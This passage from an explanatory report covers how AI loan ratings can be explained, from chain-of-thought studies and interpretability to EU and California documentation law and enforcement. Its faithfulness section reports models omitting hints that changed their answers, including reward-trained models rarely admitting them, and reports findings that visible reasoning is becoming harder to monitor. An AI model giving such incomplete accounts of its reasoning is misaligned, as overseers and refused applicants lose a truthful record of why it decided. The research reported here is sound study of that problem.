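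For the bank, attribution is most useful for quickly finding passages worth testing. A high score for the overdrafts is a good reason to rerun the application without them, but the score alone does not justify telling the applicant that the overdrafts affected the decision.

### The model's own account

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text may look to the bank like a record of how the model arrived at its rating. To some extent it is, because the model uses the text it has already written as input, and this can affect the answer. But other things may also affect the answer without appearing in the text.

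Researchers usually cannot tell what determined a model's answer, so they have nothing to check its stated reasoning against. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this problem in 2025 by adding a possible cause to the question. They gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. If the model switched to that option, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

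The models usually did not mention the hint. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The texts that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length and detail are no sign of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues also found that models that had learned to use hints to get higher scores in training mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

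Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. The study used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer, and the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. An AI judge then assessed whether the reasoning in each chain of thought depended on the hint. A more lenient procedure counted any match for telltale words as an acknowledgement, then passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three AI judges. Young also ran a separate, cruder word search on the reasoning and on the final answer.

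| Model | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, lenient procedure | Telltale words in the reasoning | Telltale words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |
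| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% | about 87.5% | about 28.6% |

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but the two are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both tests, scored 39% in Anthropic's and 74.8% in this one. Young suggests that the gap comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The rates also depend heavily on the choice of judge. Nearly all of Qwen's texts contain words from the hint, but the single judge found that the reasoning depended on the hint in only about two thirds of cases. For example, a text might mention the professor and include a plan to work out the answer independently, but still end with the professor's option.

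A model's size is a poor guide to its score. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0% with the single judge. The kind of hint made more difference. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of those attributed to the professor and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. If a loan officer writes "looks weak to me" in the file before the model reads it, her remark resembles the professor's opinion and could easily lower the rating without appearing in the model's reasons.

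The last column of the table matters most for the bank, because the paragraph in the applicant's file is the model's final answer. Several models almost never mentioned the hint there, even when they had mentioned it in their reasoning. Young reads this as systematic suppression, but the prompt required the models to select exactly one answer, which left little room for explanation. Either way, a bank that files only the final answer loses much of what the model wrote about its reasons.

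Such a test covers only the causes that the researchers planted, which were conspicuous. A model that mentions nine hints out of ten might still leave out subtler influences, such as how well a covering note is written. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses no planted hints and looks instead for contradictions in answers to ordinary test questions. A model's explanations are suspect if, for example, it gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did better than others on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

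Researchers can also cut the chain of thought short, or insert a mistake into it, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the altered part. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tried this on Claude models in 2023 and, according to Young, found that the answer depended on the chain of thought far more in some tasks than in others. A bank therefore cannot assume that a model whose answers depended on its chain of thought in a mathematics test will work the same way on loan files.

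In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) both found signs that more capable models are becoming harder to oversee through their visible reasoning. Developers may be able to counteract this. Bakker and Anwar's *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. This training made unsafe answers easier to predict from the reasoning. A good prediction may be enough for someone who wants to stop a harmful answer. But the loan applicant needs to know why she was refused, and a text could predict her refusal perfectly and still leave out the cause.

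### Reading the computation inside the model

The methods described so far work from the model's inputs and outputs. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations of individual outputs from mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model works inside. Anyone who has the parameters and the input can see every intermediate number in the computation, but it is difficult to find out what billions of numbers mean.

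A language model computes in layers. Many of the calculations take place in neurons, small units that each combine numbers from the previous step into one new number. Other parts, called attention, move information from one position in the text to another. Many researchers think a typical neuron takes part in several unrelated tasks, so a reader would learn very little from a list of active neurons.

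Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues worked around this problem in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Using the method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they trained a replacement model that imitates the original's neurons with 30 million artificial units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many stand for something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

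To explain one word of an answer, the researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features with arrows showing how they influence each other and the output. The replacement model never matches the original exactly, so the graph also contains error nodes, which make up the difference and nobody can interpret. The researchers remove features with little influence and group similar ones by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treat it as a hypothesis about the original and test it by suppressing or swapping features inside the original.

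Their addition example shows why this can be useful. The model correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. According to the graph, it used two paths at once. One estimated the sum, combining a number near 36 and a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, combining a 6 and a 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

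The model's account correctly explains how to add, but it doesn't describe what the model did. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, and nothing in that process makes them match its own calculations. The same could be true when a model explains a loan refusal, since many texts contain people's justifications for refusing loans.

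The researchers also found the last-digit features active in unexpected places, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year (1959 + 36 = 1995). When they replaced the feature for "6 + 9" with one for "9 + 9", the year changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature does what its label suggests, because 9 + 9 = 18, which ends in the same digit as the new year.

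A medical example is closer to a loan decision. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. The model's answer was "visual disturbances". The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that the prompt never mentioned. The pregnancy and the high blood pressure contributed most to these features. When the researchers suppressed them, the answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. An explanation like this would be valuable to a doctor, and a comparable one would be valuable to a loan officer.

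Such results are the exception. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they report that even these successes capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. In another medical case, they could not tell from the graph whether the model was really weighing one heart condition against another. Their prompts were also short, and each graph explains a single token. The loan file has 9,000 words and the answer is a paragraph, so the success rate for such cases could well be lower.

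The early graphs also left out what determines which information a model moves between positions in a text. A follow-up on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's researchers publish this work, adds this, though many questions remain open about attention, the mechanism that moves the information. Anthropic's blog post about the original papers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

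For now, all of this work requires the model's parameters. A bank that rents a model over the internet does not have them and would need the provider's help. An attribution graph also does not show which training data produced the model's features.

### A proof that a complete explanation must be long

Better tools will probably raise the share of outputs that researchers can explain. There is a limit to what any tool can achieve, however. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that the following four conditions cannot all hold at the same time:

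- **The environment is complex.** No short program can produce the right outputs from the inputs.
- **The model performs well.** It gives the right outputs a high probability.
- **People can understand the explanation.** The proof uses only one consequence of this condition, which is that the explanation must be short.
- **The explanation is completely faithful.** A fixed computer program can calculate from it the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes.

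This impossibility result applies to any explanation someone can write down, whereas earlier ones, including the one by Bilodeau and colleagues, concerned particular kinds of explanation, such as feature attribution.

The proof measures complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, C(y | x), which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the output y given the input x. If y is "01" repeated a million times, C is tiny because a one-line loop can print it. If y is a record of a million coin tosses, C is almost certainly close to a million bits, because there is hardly ever a much shorter program than one that lists the results.

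The measure of performance is −log Q(y | x), where Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the right output y. It is the training loss from the first section, applied to a whole output. The lower it is, the better the model. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Suppose someone has a completely faithful explanation e of how the model responds to x. By definition, a fixed program can calculate Q(y | x) from e for every possible y.
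2. Anyone who knows these probabilities can give every output a code word, with shorter code words for likelier outputs. A standard method needs at most −log Q(y | x) + 4 symbols. In binary, an output with a probability of 1 in 1,024 gets a code word of at most 14 bits.
3. The explanation, the code word and a fixed decoder together form a program that prints y when it receives x.
4. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that does this, so the program from step 3 cannot be shorter.

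Writing out the lengths gives the inequality:

−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Here |e| is the number of characters in the explanation and L is the largest number of bits that any character takes. The second logarithm accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends. The constant c is the same for every model, input and output. If C is large and the model performs well, then −log Q is small and the explanation has to be long. Averaging over all inputs and their correct outputs gives the same result for the whole environment.

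For a single output, the inequality sets only a low minimum on the explanation's length. A program can always print y by containing it, so C(y | x) is never much larger than the length of y. If the model's paragraph about the applicant has 600 characters, the inequality does not require an explanation much longer than that. Faithfulness is also easy to achieve in this case, because its definition concerns only what the model outputs. If the model gave just a label, "poor risk 90%, good risk 10%" would be a completely faithful explanation of its response to her application, even though it contains no reason. Suzuki and Wang point out that the theorem also covers internal workings if one counts the model's internal numbers as part of its output.

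The result matters more for an explanation of the whole model, because a single text has to account for the answers to every question. Suppose a model has learned a million unrelated yes-or-no facts whose answers are as patternless as coin tosses. Any program that prints all the answers has to be about a million bits long. If the model gives each right answer a probability of 0.9, the code word for the whole list takes about 152,000 bits. The explanation has to supply the other 848,000 or so. At eight bits per character, that is about 106,000 characters, or nearly 20,000 words, and a large language model has learned far more than a million facts.

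### Testing the four conditions

The mathematics is sound, so any doubts must concern how well the four conditions describe real models and real explanations.

Nobody can check directly whether an environment is complex, because no general method exists for calculating Kolmogorov complexity. Suzuki and Wang instead point out that computers could not write good text until very large models arrived, which suggests that no short program can do it. This argument is reasonable for a general chatbot but much weaker for lending. A points score with five factors is its own complete explanation, and if it predicts repayment about as well as the language model does, the proof does not rule out a full explanation. Before relying on the proof, the bank would have to show that its task needs a large model.

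"Performs well" here means that the model gives the right outputs a high probability in absolute terms, which even the best possible model may not do. If the task is to predict coin tosses, for example, the outputs are extremely complex, but the best possible model always answers "50–50", and that answer is also a complete and faithful explanation of the model. The inequality still holds because this model's −log Q is as large as the complexity of the outputs. An explanation therefore has to be long only to the extent that there is something complicated to learn, and randomness in the outputs does not add to the required length.

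Suzuki and Wang show that the part a model can learn can be arbitrarily large. Their example is a single long, patternless output that a model could memorise. This does not show how large the learnable part is for language, but that part must be considerable, because names, dates and spellings follow no short rule and a model that has not learned them performs badly.

The assumption that an understandable explanation must be short seems safe when the lengths are extreme. A model's parameters and code are together a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person who read day and night for a year would get through about four billion bits. A small model with seven billion parameters would take seven years to read, even when heavily compressed. A reader would learn nothing from the 100-billion-parameter model in the first section, which would take about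 400 years to read.

If a very long explanation were well organised and had a good index, a regulator could use it like an encyclopedia, looking up "gaps between jobs" and reading five pages. This would not contradict the theorem, which is about complete explanations, because the five pages are only a partial one. Suzuki and Wang reply to a narrower objection, that a long explanation might be easy to follow because it is repetitive. They answer that a short version would then also exist. Their reply does not cover an explanation that is like an encyclopedia, which is long without being repetitive.

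Relaxing the condition of complete faithfulness slightly does not allow a much shorter description, even though no law and no customer asks for the exact probability of every possible output. A description that gets all the probabilities a little wrong defines a model of its own, and the theorem applies to that model too. If the description predicts the right outputs nearly as well as the original model over the same range of questions, it must also be long. A short description has to predict noticeably worse or cover a narrower range of questions.

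### Explaining less, but accurately

Suzuki and Wang advise researchers to explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and advise regulators to assume that explanations will never be completely faithful.

An explanation can fall short by leaving out something that affected the output or by naming something that did not. The theorem makes only the omissions unavoidable. For example, the bank's reruns showed that more time in the job would probably have changed the rating. The bank can report this accurately in one sentence, even though it covers a tiny part of the model's behaviour. If the bank names the overdrafts because they appear in the model's paragraph, but they did not affect the rating, it has made an avoidable error. The legal standards in the previous section require the reasons given to be accurate, but none requires every reason to be given.

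How much an explanation may leave out depends on its purpose. The applicant wants to know what would change the decision, and she can learn this from a few well-chosen reruns of the model. A regulator who suspects discrimination needs to know whether names or neighbourhoods affect ratings. The bank can test that on thousands of files by changing only those details, without learning anything else about the model. Neither result helps much in deciding whether to trust the model with unusual applicants, and for that decision evidence about its internal workings might be worth the expense.

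The bank can also measure roughly how much its explanation leaves out. Suppose it believes that ratings depend mainly on time in the job, overdrafts and the style of the covering note. It turns this into a rule, uses it to predict the model's ratings for 100 untested files, and then runs the files through the model. If 88 predictions are right, the rule works for most files of this kind, and the bank can look for why it failed on the other 12. The bank should also check how well it would do by predicting "good risk" every time, since that would also be right 88 times if 88 of the files get that rating.

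Even a perfect score would be evidence only about files like those 100. If none of them contains a donation to a mosque, the bank does not know how the model treats such a donation.

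## The duty to document how a model was designed and trained

The bank can run all of these tests without knowing how the model was designed and trained, but it depends on the developer's documentation to find that out. Under the AI Act, regulators can get the most detail, companies that build on the model get less, and the public gets the least.

### The file for regulators

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The provider has to hand it over only on request from a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare this documentation unless the model is in the most advanced class, which the Act calls models with systemic risk.

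Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which depend partly on the model's size and risk. The file starts with basic facts such as the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. It must then cover the model's development:

- the training methods, and the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions
- what the developer meant the model to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters"
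- the type and origin of the data, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered it, the number of data points, and any methods for detecting unsuitable sources and biases
- the training compute and training time
- the known or estimated energy consumption.

For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also document its evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing, and how the software components fit together.

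High-risk systems need a separate file under Article 11 and Annex IV. Suppose a software firm sells the bank its credit tool, and the tool contains another developer's language model. From December 2027, the firm will have to write this file before it puts a new tool on the market, and the file must contain enough information for an authority to judge whether the tool complies with the Act. Annex IV overlaps with Annex XI but goes further. The firm must describe the system's "general logic", the trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements, how accurate the tool is for particular groups of people, and the unintended outcomes it can foresee. It must also include test reports signed and dated by the people responsible.

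### What companies building on the model receive

The software firm did not train the language model, so it needs information from the company that did. The AI Act's *Annex XII* sets the minimum that company must provide, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, the longest input it accepts, the technical means of building it into a product, and the type, origin and curation of its training data. More generally, Article 53 requires the information to give such firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do.

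The regulators' file must cover why the developer made its design choices, how much computing it used, and how it looked for biases in the data, but the developer does not have to tell the software firm any of this. Yet the firm has to describe design choices and training data in its own Annex IV file. To address this, Annex IV requires the firm to describe which outside models it used and how it integrated or modified them, and Article 25 requires a written agreement with suppliers about the information the firm needs. If the developer supplies little, the file on the credit tool could lack detail about the component that rates the applicants, even if the rest is thorough.

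The software firm could also retrain the language model on its own loan data. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would normally become the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the retraining used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 100-billion-parameter model in the first section, that threshold is 4 × 10^24 operations, far more than a lender's software supplier is likely to use.

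### The Model Documentation Form and the ten-year rule

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these lists into a Model Documentation Form, which providers that sign the Code's transparency chapter can use to show that they comply with the Act. The form marks which entries may go to the AI Office, to national authorities and to companies building on the model. For example, the AI Office can get the number of parameters to two significant figures, while companies building on the model get a broad range. One entry covers how and why the developer made its key design choices. Signatories also promise to answer further requests from companies building on the model, normally within 14 days.

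The provider of a high-risk system must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 53 sets no period for general-purpose models, but a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU who keeps a copy for ten years. Signatories of the Code also promise to keep each version of their documentation until ten years after the model's release.

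The ten years run from the tool's release, not from its last use. If the bank uses a nine-year-old tool to refuse someone, the provider may lawfully discard the documentation a year later. The rule covers only the documentation, not the training data, the checkpoints or the messages in which engineers argued about a setting, although an investigator would need such material to check whether the documentation is true.

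### The public summary of training content

The duty to publish a summary of the training content also covers open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) supplies the form. The provider must publish the completed form by the time the model goes on the EU market. If the provider trains the model on further data that changes the answers on the form, it must update the form every six months, or sooner after a major change.

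The form covers all stages of training, but the amount of detail depends on where the data came from:

| Source of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones (over 3% of all public data of that type used in training), and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
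| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the provider scraped | The names and behaviour of its crawlers, the collection period, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Users of the provider's products | Whether it used their data, and from which services |
| Output of other AI models | The names of those models if they are on the market, otherwise a description |

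The provider reports the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A dataset at the top of the middle range is 10,000 times the size of one at the bottom. The provider does not have to publish how much of the text came from each source, so a reader cannot tell whether legal documents made up a tenth of the training text or a thousandth.

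The Commission chose this level of detail to protect trade secrets, relying on a recital that calls for a summary comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. The summary is mainly meant to help people exercise rights they already have, above all copyright. A large newspaper can probably find its domain name in a properly completed list. A small blog's domain is probably among the 90% that the provider may leave out, so its author can only ask the provider, which the Commission encourages but does not oblige to answer. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own template, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission replaced precise figures with broad ranges.

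### Facts, reasons and understanding

A provider that wants to complete these documents honestly will find some entries much harder than others.

| What the provider needs | Examples from Annexes IV and XI |
|---|---|
| A record or a measurement | Origin of the data, number of parameters, training compute, energy, test results |
| The reason for a decision | Key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, selection of data, trade-offs |
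| An understanding of the finished model | Relevance of the parameters, general logic of the system, foreseeable unintended outcomes |

A provider can easily supply facts it recorded, and it can calculate some others afterwards. Annex XI allows a provider that never measured its energy use to estimate it from the computing resources used. If the 1.2 × 10^25 operations ran on chips that each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the training took about 8.3 million hours of chip time. If each chip drew 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the training used about 10 gigawatt-hours. The estimate could easily be off by a third, but a regulator can check every step of the calculation.

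Reasons are different because they exist only if somebody had them. Developers settle many design choices by trying several options and keeping the one that scores best, so "it scored better" may be the whole rationale, which is legitimate but explains little. The Act also does not require anyone to record a reason when making the decision. The file has to be ready at release, and by then the engineer who set the quality cut-off for web pages may have left the company. A colleague can fill in the entry with a sensible reason, such as removing spam, but it may have little to do with why the cut-off is 0.7 rather than 0.6.

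The remaining entries require knowledge that the provider may be unable to get. The provider can partly complete the entry on unintended outcomes by testing for them, as long as it lists what it tested and does not imply that the list is complete, but the entry on parameters is harder.

### The relevance of the different parameters

For a traditional points score, this entry takes a few minutes to write. The five factors are the parameters, their relevance is the number of points each can add, and the table in the second section would be enough of an answer. The rule's drafters may have had a system like this in mind. The phrase comes from the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which applied it to high-risk systems before the law had any rules on general-purpose models. A 2019 EU regulation on online platforms also uses "main parameters" for the criteria that determine the ranking of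 search results.

A language model that reads a loan file has no such list of criteria. "Parameters" could instead refer to the settings that engineers choose for training, such as the size of each adjustment. A provider can list those and give its reasons for them. But a few lines earlier, Annex XI requires "the architecture and number of parameters", where the word can only mean the numbers inside the model. Lawyers normally expect a word to keep the same meaning throughout a list.

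On that reading, the provider would have to find out how much each parameter matters. The most direct method is to set one parameter to zero, run the model on some text and see how much the loss rises. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so for a model with 100 billion parameters, a test of just 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 operations. Testing all the parameters one at a time would take 2 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the 1.2 × 10^25 used to train the model. With 500 billion parameters, the same test would take 25 times as many operations.

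A shortcut avoids most of this cost. The training program already calculates how steeply the loss L changes with each parameter θᵢ, so the provider can estimate the effect of removing it:

change in loss ≈ −θᵢ × ∂L/∂θᵢ

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, but it covers every parameter in a single pass. The result is a list of 100 billion numbers that takes up about 200 gigabytes, as much space as the model itself, and no regulator could use it.

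The list would also mislead, because parameters work together. If two of them do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look irrelevant, but removing both makes the model fail. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh set at least half the parameters of models with around 175 billion to zero and adjusted the rest to compensate. The models predicted text almost as well as before. But in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that removing a single parameter from a model with seven billion was enough to make it produce gibberish.

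These findings do address relevance, and a provider could repeat such tests on its own model. But the tests concern whether the model works at all, and do not reveal which parameters make it mark an applicant down for a gap between jobs. The tracing methods in the previous section come closer to answering that question, but they usually fail even on short prompts.

In a truthful entry for the 100-billion-parameter model, the provider might therefore report that two thirds of the parameters belong to the neurons and most of the others to attention. It might add that the model loses two points on standard tests if half of all the parameters are removed, and becomes useless if any one of a handful is removed (these figures are invented). The provider would also have to admit that it does not know what nearly all the parameters contribute to any particular behaviour.

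The law leaves room for such an answer. Annex XI requires this item only "as applicable", and a provider could argue that it does not apply to individual parameters. The Model Documentation Form leaves even more room. It puts the phrase in an entry on the training process, and its sample answer describes random starting values, a standard training algorithm and two stages of training, but does not say what any parameter does. A signatory that writes a similar paragraph probably meets the AI Office's expectations.

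In practice, the entry demands much less than its wording suggests. If a provider does not know what certain groups of parameters do, saying so is neither incorrect nor misleading. Writing that they "handle" reasoning or fairness when nobody has tested this would be riskier, because the Commission can fine providers for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a request.

### How much developers disclose

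Outsiders cannot see the files that providers keep for regulators, so the evidence on disclosure comes from what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four concern the resources used to build the company's flagship model (such as data and computing), 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

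The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the three years of the index, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The results by topic are more relevant to the duty to document:

| Topic | IBM | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI | All 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 100% | 25% | 33% | 33% | 8% | 31% |
| Size and make-up of the data | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 15% |
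| Computing and energy | 100% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 0% | 26% |
| Basic facts about the model | 100% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 38% |
| Acceptable use policy | 80% | 100% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 69% |

Companies publish rules for their customers but disclose little about how they made their models. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell to businesses, published the compute and energy used in the final training run. These figures are among the easiest to record, so ignorance is unlikely to explain most of the nondisclosure. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits and commercial rivalry. They add that developers disclose least about the models thought to have used the most compute.

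IBM's answers also show how much a single figure depends on its definition. IBM put the cost of one small model at about $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for searching for good settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for later training and experiments. If a company reported only the cost of the final run, its figure would be accurate but would cover only a fifth of the total.

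The average was 58 in 2024, but the drop since then overstates how much companies have cut back on disclosure, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and added companies that scored poorly. Some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The index also covers models that were flagships in May 2025, before the EU duties began. A company that scored zero on computing could still have the figures ready for the AI Office.

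The public summaries are a better test of the law itself. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) broke the Commission's template into 242 points. They scored each point 1, ½ or 0, weighted it by importance and combined the results into marks for transparency and usefulness. In January 2026, after a long search, they had only five documents to mark, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* notes that three large companies had released new models without a meaningful summary, although they had signed the Code of Practice.

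The Swiss AI Initiative, a public research effort, produced the best of the five, for its Apertus models. It scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A Microsoft document for Phi-4, which may not have been an attempt at the official summary, scored 33% and 25%. One of its answers about data was that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information.

A high score does not always mean the reader learns much. Bria AI scored 95% for usefulness partly because it trains only on licensed data, which the template requires hardly any information about. Blankvoort and colleagues also had no access to the training data, so they could judge whether an answer was clear and complete but had little way to check whether it was true.

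By August 2026, when the Commission could start imposing fines, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the Dublin group's update to that study, had counted 39 summaries, including ones from Google, Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The group found no provider that listed the websites it had scraped, although the template explicitly requires this. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, but not which of its many dated versions they had used, so nobody can check whether those versions included a given page.

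The figure of 20 missing summaries is less certain, partly because it depends on what counts as a separate model. For example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the AI Accountability Lab accepts that OpenAI may not owe a second one if Sol is a version of Luna. The absence of nearly all Chinese developers is clearer, as the group found a summary from only one, MiniMax.

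Publication surged just before the deadline, which suggests that the prospect of fines led companies to publish when a year of unenforced legal duty had not. The prospect of fines had much less effect on the quality of what they published.

### California's law on training data

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites. The law lists twelve items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the period of collection, and whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted material. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces both this law and the EU summary partly to academics who had campaigned for something like nutrition labels for AI.

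California goes beyond the EU template by requiring a developer to disclose when it first used each dataset and how the datasets serve the system's purpose. Both require the developer to disclose whether it bought or licensed data, but only the EU requires a list of scraped domains. California's law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair business practices to enforce it.

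AB 2013 also covers systems released since 1 January 2022, almost three years before the state adopted it. A developer that still offers such a system may have to describe data its staff collected when no law required them to list it. The EU gives providers of legacy models until August 2027 to comply and lets them state and justify gaps they cannot fill. AB 2013 has no comparable allowance, but it requires only a "high-level" summary, which leaves some room for vagueness.

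Three days before the law took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. xAI argued that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, so forcing it to publish the details amounts to taking its property without compensation. It also argued that the law compels speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague for a company to know how much it must disclose. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

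The trade-secret argument has some force against a demand for complete lists and exact proportions, which could help a rival copy a dataset. It is weaker against a demand for a general description, which xAI had published for its Grok model under EU law by August. The argument also conflicts with xAI's complaint about vagueness, because the state could fix the vagueness by specifying exactly what developers must disclose, and this would expose more of what xAI wants to protect.

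Two other state laws are often discussed with AB 2013 but mainly concern safety practices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments, and all must report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended to follow SB 53 closely, takes effect in January 2027. A developer can comply with both laws without disclosing where its training data came from or why it chose a particular design.

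### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to demand information, test models and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that the AI Office can also order corrective measures. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company solely for refusing an information request, and that the powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters.

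The AI Office also opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on a model. The software firm behind the credit tool could use the channel for companies if the developer of its language model withheld the information in Annex XII. National authorities will enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, including Annex IV, and many countries are behind schedule. By March 2026, according to 高, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points, which were due in August 2025.

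The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information", Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, thinks the requests show that the AI Office now expects companies to have drafted their documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety and security duties.

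Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the requests in more detail, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge. The Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, including some that had not published a training summary and others that had ignored informal questions. Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

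A series of security incidents at large AI developers that summer probably influenced the timing. Boursorama's headline, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), mentions them. The Commission has started with theft, outside testing and copyright, and none of the reported questions concerns the rationale for design choices or the relevance of parameters. A company can answer the questions asked so far from its records, and a wrong answer to them is easier to expose.

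If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine for not replying, according to Euractiv. No fine or finding of a breach appears to have followed by early December 2026.

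## The duty to log what a system does

The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. The logs cover what technical documentation does not, such as how a model handled a particular loan application.

### Articles 12, 19 and 26

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot when a system may become dangerous or has changed in ways not foreseen in its original assessment. They must also help the provider monitor the system after release and the deployer monitor it in use.

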